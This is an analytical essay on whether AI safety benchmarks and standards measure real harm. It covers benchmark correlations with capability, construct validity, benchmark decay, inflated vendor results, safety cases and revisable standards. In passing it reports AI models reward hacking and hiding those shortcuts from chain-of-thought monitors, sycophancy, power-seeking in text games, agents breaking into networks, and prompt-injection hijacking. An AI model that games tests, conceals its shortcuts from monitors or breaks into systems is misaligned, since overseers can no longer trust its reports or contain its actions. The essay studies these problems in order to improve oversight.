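They began by giving each of 26 chat models one score for general ability. They took the models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, including MMLU, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then found the set of weights that separated the models most. If bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, the model's ability score is

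aᵢ = w₁bᵢ₁ + w₂bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂bᵢ₁₂.

This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in all the results.

They then ranked the models by ability and again by each safety benchmark, with the safest model at the top, and compared the two rankings. The usual formula for this, Spearman's correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and each d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order in both rankings except that the top two swap places, ρ is 0.9, or 90 percent. For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, is 81.5 percent. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low.

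| Benchmark | What earns a good score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
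| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −86% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study mostly followed the models' ability, though that share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA is included because its creators proposed it for research on supervising models that can answer questions their supervisors can't, but most developers report it as a science test.

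Even when everybody agrees on what to measure, the choice of formula can decide whether the measure follows ability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 90 percent confidence and gets 90 percent right, while another is 60 percent confident and gets 60 percent right. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a calibration error of zero. On the Brier score, a common alternative in which lower is better, they get 0.09 and 0.24 because it also rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20 percent for calibration error.

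Developers can also report whichever half of a benchmark suits them. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about people from different groups. In the ambiguous half, the text does not contain the answer, so a model that names somebody is probably relying on a stereotype. The other half supplies the answer and mainly tests reading. BBQ includes it only for contrast, and scores on it had a 77 percent correlation with ability, compared with −37 percent for the ambiguous half. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had nevertheless reported the reading half as a safety metric.

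The study has limits that matter for standards. Its models had from half a billion to 70 billion or more parameters, and across so wide a range almost any skill increases with size. A regulator would more often compare a few leading models of similar ability, where the correlations could be weaker. With 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39 percent could plausibly be due to chance, so the results for Discrim-Eval and human jailbreaks may reflect no relationship. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues advise repeating the calculation as training methods change.

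The underlying property still matters when the correlation is high. People are better off with a model that avoids misconceptions, however it came to do so. But it is a problem if a law or a buyer rewards the score as evidence of safety work, because the easiest way to raise a TruthfulQA score is to train a more capable model. In the same study, the more capable models had more knowledge of biological, chemical and computer attacks.

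### What benchmark writers leave undefined

The problem of measuring the wrong thing goes beyond safety tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. Of 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model and then 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and the reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each.

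Nearly all of the papers had at least one weakness, often in the definition of what they were trying to measure. Although 78 percent gave a definition, almost half of those definitions were contested, leaving about 41 percent with one that most specialists would accept. Benchmarks for alignment, or how well a model's behaviour fits what people want, often had contested definitions because they aimed to measure qualities such as "harmlessness".

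The tasks were often far from real use. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12 percent took all their questions from datasets chosen because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the AIME school competition as an example of the danger. Contestants may not use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the awkward numbers in an engineer's spreadsheet.

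Only 16 percent of the papers used margins of error or statistical tests to compare models. Only about half gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what they claimed it did, and 31 percent compared it with a more realistic setting.

Two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers for the review, and their agreement score was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a question with two possible answers, that means agreeing about 76 percent of the time. The broad pattern should still hold, but a difference of a few percentage points between two faults should not count for much. Because the review covers conference papers, it does not show whether the companies' unpublished tests are any better.

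### How the writers of safety benchmarks test their own products

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026). The participants hoped that benchmarks would let people compare companies and hold them to account, but they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety work. Those in industry relied on testers who tried to make the model misbehave, on user logs and on user feedback, and kept changing their tests as new problems turned up.

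Four of the five had not updated their benchmarks since publication and did not plan to. One of the four had originally meant to, but never learned whether anyone was using the benchmark and lost the incentive. The fifth updates regularly and estimates an expiry date for each dataset, assuming that any published question will soon end up in AI developers' training data.

Five people recruited largely through the researchers' contacts are far too few to represent an industry, and none of them focused on weapons or hacking. Still, they had more reason than most to believe in published benchmarks. Their account also raises again the problem of who holds the data, because evaluations that keep up with real use depend on logs that only the operator has. The tests that outsiders can read don't change after publication.

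The interviews help explain why safety benchmarks so often avoid hard cases. One participant had organised repeated training sessions and rounds of marking because even clinical psychiatrists disagreed about which replies were harmful. Li and colleagues also cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94 percent of which disclosed uncertainty about how to label their items. Benchmark writers often respond by removing the items on which raters disagree. If three out of five psychiatrists think a reply about dieting is dangerous, the writers may drop the reply and keep only the cases that everybody finds obvious. This makes the score more repeatable, but the test covers less of what worries doctors.

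### How a benchmark wears out

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use a simple model to explain why an unchanged benchmark becomes less informative. A system's score is

s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is its true quality, ξ is any consistent bias, ε is random error and B is the validity of the benchmark. Each question adds to B only if its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, since a question that every model answers, or none does, cannot separate them. A question also adds less if developers have seen it or trained on others like it.

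Suppose a new benchmark has 100 secret questions, all near the right difficulty. Two years later, 60 have become easy for models, and exposure has halved the value of the other 40. B has fallen from 100 to 20, so the random error in each score is five times as large. Exposure can also raise all scores, which enters the formula as bias. Better models make a benchmark less useful even if nobody cheats. Each new round of questions near the frontier costs more because fewer experts can write them, and whoever pays for them gets only part of the benefit. This is theory, but it is consistent with the developer who saw no reason to keep a benchmark up to date.

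Some companies have also tried to look better than they were. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, recount that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, admitted that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and kept this secret until it announced a high score. It had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. It may have kept the promise, but outsiders had no way to check. Both cases involve tests of ability, which bring publicity. Companies would be at least as tempted to inflate a safety score that decided whether they could sell a model.

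### Google's training penalty

A measure can become unreliable under pressure without anyone intending it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. If the model also writes this plan in its reasoning, a monitor can catch it.

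Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of how training pressure affects that written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. Google examined a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while the features of its solutions that go with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who looked only at the word count would have concluded that the model had largely stopped taking shortcuts.

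To see how these figures fit together, assume that the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, from 100 at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Frequency of hacking-related words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

Shortcuts that the model didn't mention, which are the hardest to catch, more than quadrupled. Those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Counting words therefore exaggerated the drop in what a monitor could see and wrongly indicated that cheating had decreased.

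Google also ran a similar training run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall in the other run. This is one small run with one comparison, and the size of the effect could be quite different in another model. Goodhart's law predicts a fall, because the training could reward clean-looking reasoning directly, much as the federal exhaust test rewarded clean driving on one schedule.

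A model's written reasoning can also mislead even when nobody targets it in training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models on tasks with exploitable scoring. When they added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour, the models learned to take shortcuts while writing as if they were solving the problem. If a standard required developers to report how often their models' reasoning mentions cheating, they could therefore satisfy it easily, deliberately or by accident. Counting shortcuts in the finished work is harder but much closer to measuring what people care about.

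### Tests of dangerous abilities

The case for AI measures is strongest when they test for dangerous abilities. A close link with general ability is not a flaw in these tests, because a model that knows more can help an attacker more. The WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and computer attacks, had correlations of −81 to −88 percent with general ability in the safetywashing study. Its scores are still most useful when they depart from that pattern, for example when a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a capable model. But answering questions about a pathogen is very different from helping somebody make one, as OpenAI recognised in its experiment with biologists and students.

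Hacking tests can come much closer to the harm. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network, which had no deliberately planted weakness, in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the two newer models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error had given them extra access at the start.

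The events of 2026 support these tests in one respect. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two results, so the institute was measuring an ability that models could use on real systems.

The timing is less reassuring, because one of Claude's accidental break-ins happened in January, three months before any model had beaten even the institute's small network. In November 2025 Anthropic had already reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. People chose the targets and directed that campaign, whereas the institute's models worked unaided. The institute's results are therefore easier to justify as a warning than as a pass mark. Success on a realistic network is good evidence that a model is dangerous, but failure is only weak evidence of safety, because real attackers can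 look for softer targets, add human judgement or run many copies at once, as happened at Hugging Face.

### Is an imperfect measure better than none?

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that every shared measure in this history was flawed, and that some were useful anyway. Highleyman's punch cards were a makeshift sample of handwriting, but testing on them showed that one program was far less accurate than its inventors had reported. The LA-4 cycle helped to clean the air even though it left out hard acceleration. Branford and Kraft, both severe critics, accept that benchmarks stay in use partly because nobody has a better alternative. Esposito and Zhang say that the scores still have some use, but are less precise than they look as a benchmark ages.

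This reply is persuasive when the easiest way to pass the test also reduces the harm. The catalytic converters that carmakers fitted to pass the LA-4 also worked on most roads. Similarly, if attackers keep changing their methods when they test a model's safeguards, a developer who makes the safeguards harder to defeat in the test has probably made them harder to defeat elsewhere. The same is not true of a truthfulness test that a developer can pass by training a bigger model, or of a word count that falls when the model's output no longer mentions its shortcuts.

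An uninformative score can also do harm if it makes people less careful. Li and colleagues interviewed benchmark developers, one of whom worried about giving companies "a false sense" of safety. Another thought a good result mainly let a company say its product was okay. A hospital buying a chatbot might see a reassuring score and skip a trial it would otherwise have run, which would leave its patients worse off than if the benchmark did not exist.

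Shared measures can depend on a single company, too. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of offensive language, relies on a program, Perspective API, to score models' answers. Branford and Kraft note that Perspective is due to shut down. Researchers who switch to another program will no longer know whether a change in a model's score comes from the model or the new program.

An imperfect measure seems useful for finding faults and for comparing models under the same conditions. A legal pass mark needs stronger evidence, because it gives developers a reason to look for the easiest way to pass and leads buyers to think the question of safety is settled.

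### Predictions that nobody has checked against harm

The missing evidence is mostly about outcomes. For most of the measures in the companies' frameworks, nobody seems to have published the equivalent of a bank's backtest. Several important predictions remain unchecked:

- Anthropic had an early warning threshold for dangerous autonomy when it released Claude 3. No outcome data showed that models above that level caused more trouble than models below it.
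- Tests of uplift measure performance on laboratory exercises. The step from there to more real attacks is an inference.
- A good score on a bias benchmark should mean fairer decisions when a bank or an employer uses the model. The benchmark does not follow any applicants to find out.
- Nobody has compared rates of serious incidents above and below the laws' thresholds for training compute, and the reporting duties that could supply the figures are very new.

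Waiting for more operating data will not help much with the rarest harms. Suppose one model creates a 2 percent chance each year of a biological attack and another a 0.2 percent chance. The probability of ten years without an attack is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent, for the first and 98 percent for the second. Ten years without an attack would therefore hardly distinguish the two models, although the first is ten times as dangerous. Regulators will have to judge tests for such harms by how closely the tasks resemble the steps of a real attack, and accept that experience may never confirm that the threshold is right.

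It takes less time to check whether a test tracks a common harm. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. With numbers that large, the company could find out fairly quickly whether a model that scores better on its new test for emotional reliance leaves fewer of those people worse off. It would have to follow what happened to them after the conversation, with their consent, and nobody outside the company could make the comparison without its records.

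## 2025 and 2026: when to fix AI metrics and how to keep them open to change

It may take years to find out whether a good score on an AI test means less harm in use. Companies want to know now what they will have to measure, and regulators need something to enforce, so officials often have to adopt a measure before anyone has checked it. People who work on AI standards disagree about how long to wait, who should choose the measures, and whether standards should specify a number at all.

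### The case for settling measures early

One argument for early standards is commercial. A company might train a model, a second adapt it for medical use and a third sell the result to hospitals. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that unless such companies are willing to take each other's word, they need an agreed standard for checking that the others' parts work as promised. Yoo expects each industry to have its own standard, since a single one could hardly cover both cars and criminal law.

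*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that leading developers first agree, through the Frontier Model Forum, on which early signs of dangerous ability to test for. Formal bodies such as NIST or CEN and CENELEC would then continue the work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects leading companies' practices to become a benchmark for everyone else. Buyers would soon have something to compare, but a formal committee that received a finished list from the industry would find it hard to start from scratch.

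Supporters of private standards also think that governments are too slow. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, recall that European officials spent over a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each system would serve one purpose, then had to rewrite it after ChatGPT came out. In the United States, a new federal workplace safety rule can take 10 to 12 years, according to *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023). Mueller and Yoo admit that industry may capture private standards, but they want people to compare them with regulation as it works in practice, not with an unattainable ideal.

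Yet Mueller and Yoo warn that a premature safety standard could give "only the illusion of safety". In the 1980s ISO, backed by many governments, planned a set of rules for computer networks in advance, but the rules proved too complicated. The rival Internet Engineering Task Force approved a method only after engineers had shown that it worked, and the internet came to use its methods. Mueller and Yoo's advice is good, but in a new field most of the tests with a record of working will be those of the early operators.

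### What standards experts told the Oxford researchers

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi looked at how well formal standards bodies cope with language models, using bias standards as their example. They interviewed 50 experts, including standards writers, people at competing organisations, and users in government and business.

Most interviewees thought international standards could help, but said few companies had adopted the existing ones. Industry groups and government institutes publish similar documents, and companies feel overwhelmed by the choice. Some interviewees doubted that one standard could settle a question of values for every country. One interviewee said a standard based on the American four-fifths rule for hiring would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom.

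The process was also slow. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, and efforts to include more people have slowed the work further, because newcomers reopen questions that others had nearly settled. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Another said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some companies place staff on several national committees and so can influence more than one country's vote. OpenAI and some other AI developers were largely absent. They have no tradition of taking part, and their products work without common standards.

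Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand well, and leave "leading-edge" ones to quicker organisations. These include the government AI institutes and MLCommons, an industry and research group that publishes benchmarks. An ISO standard could then require a company to test for bias before release, while a separate specification named the current test. ISO would not have to amend its standard each time a benchmark stopped being useful.

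This seems a sensible way to move faster, but it shifts the choice of metric to organisations that work more closely with AI developers and have fewer procedural checks. It may also suit some subjects better than others. Roberts and Ziosi studied only fairness in language models and do not claim that their findings apply to every AI risk.

### Tests that look like standards

Abdu and Jacobs object to talking about AI evaluations as if they were standards. They call this the "standards metaphor" and think it gives the evaluations "unearned authority". In most industries, a committee first agrees on what a product must do, and engineers then evaluate products against that agreement. AI developers often publish an evaluation before any such agreement exists, and policymakers treat it as if there were one.

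They also see it as a way to delay regulation. Their example is testimony to the US Senate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, said the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and asked for money to improve it. Amodei's description was accurate, though, and better measurement would help regulators too.

Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations, and they want experts in the harm and the people affected to have a say. Setting standards first could repeat ISO's mistake with computer networks if a committee had to specify a test before anyone had tried one. But a committee can agree on which harm matters, and to whom, without a test for it. It could wait to choose a test until several groups have tried theirs.

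### Safety cases and liability

Another way to avoid fixing a test too early is to require a safety case, as the UN's driving rules do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a version for AI in which a regulator sets a maximum level of risk and the developer argues, with evidence, that its product stays below that level. The evidence can change without a new rule. A developer might at first show that its model cannot carry out a serious cyber attack. Once the model can, the developer would have to show that its safeguards work.

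The regulator still has to set the upper limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) stresses that a safety case can show that a system meets a limit but cannot determine what the limit should be, and it criticises AI companies for confusing the two. If the developer both sets the limit and writes the safety case, the flexibility mostly benefits the developer.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" more than the method behind it. Safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers normally start one early in development and maintain it until the system is retired. AI developers mostly use theirs to justify a release after the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and bird-strike tests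 are only part of the evidence. The usual AI argument is closer to saying that a model is safe because testers didn't find anything wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which writing the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the company has built.

Liability would require even less agreement in advance. Yoo argues that the company selling the final product bears most of the liability, so it has a strong incentive not to release a badly designed or biased one. Liability works best when victims can tell what harmed them, which is often difficult with AI. A court would also need some idea of what counts as reasonable care, and might take it from the company's own compliance file, as Just Security predicts.

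### How to keep a metric open to change

A committee that adopts a number can make it easier to revise by giving it an expiry date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes that every AI governance document state which events end its validity, how long it can go without a new check, and who must start that check. The paper finds no current AI governance document with such a statement. The proposal is modeled on DO-330, an aviation standard that specifies which changes require engineers to requalify a software tool. The 2014 curve for plug-in hybrids was also provisional, but it had no expiry date.

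*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar process for individual tests. It lists seven reasons to retire a benchmark or part of it. Models may have reached nearly the top score or memorised the questions. The task may no longer matter, its assumptions may no longer hold, or the meaning of its terms may have changed. The data may be unbalanced, or too many of the answers may be wrong. One study it cites found errors in 57 percent of the MMLU virology questions it checked. The EU's AI Office could publish a list of retired benchmarks, with reasons, alternatives and advice on interpreting old results.

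It is fair to let developers appeal against a decision, but a company whose model does well on the old test would have a reason to appeal just to delay the change. A test can also expire before anyone has a replacement. The authority must then renew a test it no longer trusts or do without one.

Some proposals would automate part of the revision. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) describes software that would read enforcement logs, find rules that raise too many false alarms or that people routinely bypass, and recommend changes. Someone would still have to judge whether a bypassed rule is bad or is a good rule that people have learned to evade. *CENTRY* (2026) presents a method that keeps re-estimating an AI system's risk from what the system observes and does. If the risk is too high, the method restricts the system, for instance by cutting off unreliable data. It doesn't change the risk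 limit, which people must still set. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends regularly updating compute thresholds and the rules for counting compute, since a threshold means little if companies count differently.

An automatic formula is harder to lobby than a committee, but it can make a bad trend legal. Suppose the rules cap each company's incident rate at the previous year's industry average. If the average rises from 2 to 3 per million tasks, the next year's cap rises to 3. The largest operator has the most influence over the average. If it has 80 percent of the recorded use and a rate of 4, while everyone else has a rate of 1, the average is 3.4.

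A committee could instead use several measures in parallel. Yoo recommends combining theoretical analysis, checks on the development process, laboratory tests and trials in public. Yoo's example is an IEEE standard on automated driving, which lists 23 attributes that can be verified by inspection and six that can be demonstrated only in real-world use. Mueller and Yoo also want rival standards to compete, so that users can learn which ones work. With several measures or standards in use, a developer can't do well on all of them by training for a single test.

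The weakness is that companies may choose the measure that flatters them. Suppose each of five independent tests has a 5 percent chance of showing an improvement where there is none. A developer that reports only its best result has a

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 percent

chance of announcing a false improvement. A rule that makes it publish all five results would largely solve this, at the cost of more testing.

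Independent access to raw records would help with any revision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders assess safety and security practices at leading AI companies, and warns that any legal threshold for requiring audits must be easy to change. An auditor with the original logs could calculate a proposed metric for past years before a committee adopted it. With only the company's summary, the auditor could check little beyond the metric the company had already chosen. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes more limited access through a verifiable log that would show regulators, insurers and operators whether a system still had permission to run. This would prevent disputes about a system's status but would not let anyone recalculate the risk. Even with fuller access, the company may decide what the auditor can publish, as METR found at Anthropic.

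The last method is to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a change. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects treating validation as a "one-time certificate" and asks institutions to specify how new information could lead to further review. For example, a committee could agree to reconsider a test if models that passed it caused as many serious incidents over 18 months as models that failed. Nobody could then redefine success after seeing the results. Companies might still bargain for a trigger that will almost never occur, or for one that depends on incidents only they can detect.

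*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) takes the opposite view. It favours open-ended standards that let regulators act without stating beforehand what type of information they need, because AI changes in ways that are hard to predict. The most important evidence may be something that nobody thought to list. But a regulator with complete discretion can also decide that no evidence is ever enough. A safer rule would list events that oblige the regulator to hold a review, and leave it free to hold one for other reasons.

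### How to judge whether a standard worked

All of these devices depend on knowing whether the current metric serves its purpose. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, proposes a way to find out. Lane wrote the report under an agreement with NIST, which published it, but it does not necessarily reflect NIST policy. Lane finds little earlier work on whether standards achieve their goals, partly because people often treat a published standard as the goal.

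The method comes from the evaluation of social programmes, and Lane notes that nobody has yet applied it to standards. It begins with a theory of change, an account of how each step should lead to the next. Lane's main examples concern the matching of records from different databases, but the method also suits a test of prompt injection, the attack in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent:

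| Step | For a prompt injection standard |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Security experts, known attacks, records from agent makers |
| Activities | A committee agrees on a test |
| Output | A published standard for measuring how often attacks succeed |
| Outcome | Companies use the test and fix the weaknesses it finds |
| Goal | Attackers hijack fewer agents in real use |

The evaluator then needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Imagine that companies which adopt the test had 20 hijackings per million tasks in the year before and 12 in the year after. It is tempting to credit the standard with the whole fall of 8. But suppose that the rate at companies which did not adopt it also fell, from 22 to 17, because all models had become better at ignoring hidden instructions. The estimated effect is

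(12 − 20) − (17 − 22) = −3.

The standard prevented about 3 hijackings per million tasks, and the other 5 would probably have disappeared anyway. If attackers had improved instead and the rate at the other companies had risen by 5, the same fall of 8 would imply that the standard had prevented about 13 per million.

This calculation, called difference in differences, assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Lane warns that companies that adopt a voluntary standard may differ from the rest. Careful companies might adopt the test first and would have improved faster than others even without it. An evaluator could match adopters with non-adopters of similar size that sell similar products. If a law required the test only for companies above a certain revenue, the evaluator could compare those just above and just below it.

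The count of hijackings can also be misleading. Suppose the true rate at the adopting companies falls from 24 to 15, but the standard also helps them detect 80 percent of hijackings instead of 50 percent. They will record 12 in both years, and the standard will seem to have had no effect. An outside investigator would need to search a sample of the logs from both years in the same way.

If hijackings don't fall, the theory of change helps locate the problem. Perhaps few companies adopted the standard, or companies ran the test but ignored the results. If test scores improved and hijackings did not, the metric is probably at fault and needs replacing. Lane points out that the counterfactual can be a different standard, and a committee considering a replacement needs that comparison. A government could randomly assign some of its agencies to use the old test when buying agents and others to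 use the new one.

Such a study should begin before the standard takes effect, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the earlier figures later. Its results may still come too late to be useful. Lane notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, and although studies of AI may give answers sooner, few current tests will still be in use in five years. Lane accepts that some standards can't be evaluated at all because there will be too few cases or too many other influences.

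### The cost of frequent revision

Frequent changes cause problems even when each one improves the metric. San Joaquin and colleagues recognise that a new benchmark interrupts rankings and can invalidate earlier claims, and they recommend clear version numbers. Retesting is easier for AI than for cars, because a developer can quickly run a new benchmark on an old model. Outsiders can do this only while they still have access to the model.

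Revisions also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If each revision requires $200,000 of new tests, a company with annual revenue of $1 billion spends 0.02 percent of it, and a start-up with $2 million spends 10 percent. Revising the test every four years would lower the start-up's cost to an average of 2.5 percent of revenue a year. Abdu and Jacobs note that powerful companies may support complex standards because the burden keeps competitors out. Narayanan and colleagues suggest a government office to help smaller businesses comply, and funds to give people access to standards.

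Helping smaller organisations pay for compliance would not give them a say in what the next version measures. Mueller and Yoo warn that short comment periods speed up a standard but shut out people who lack the resources to respond in time. A committee that revised its test every year and allowed four weeks for comments would hear mainly from people whose employers pay them to follow its work.
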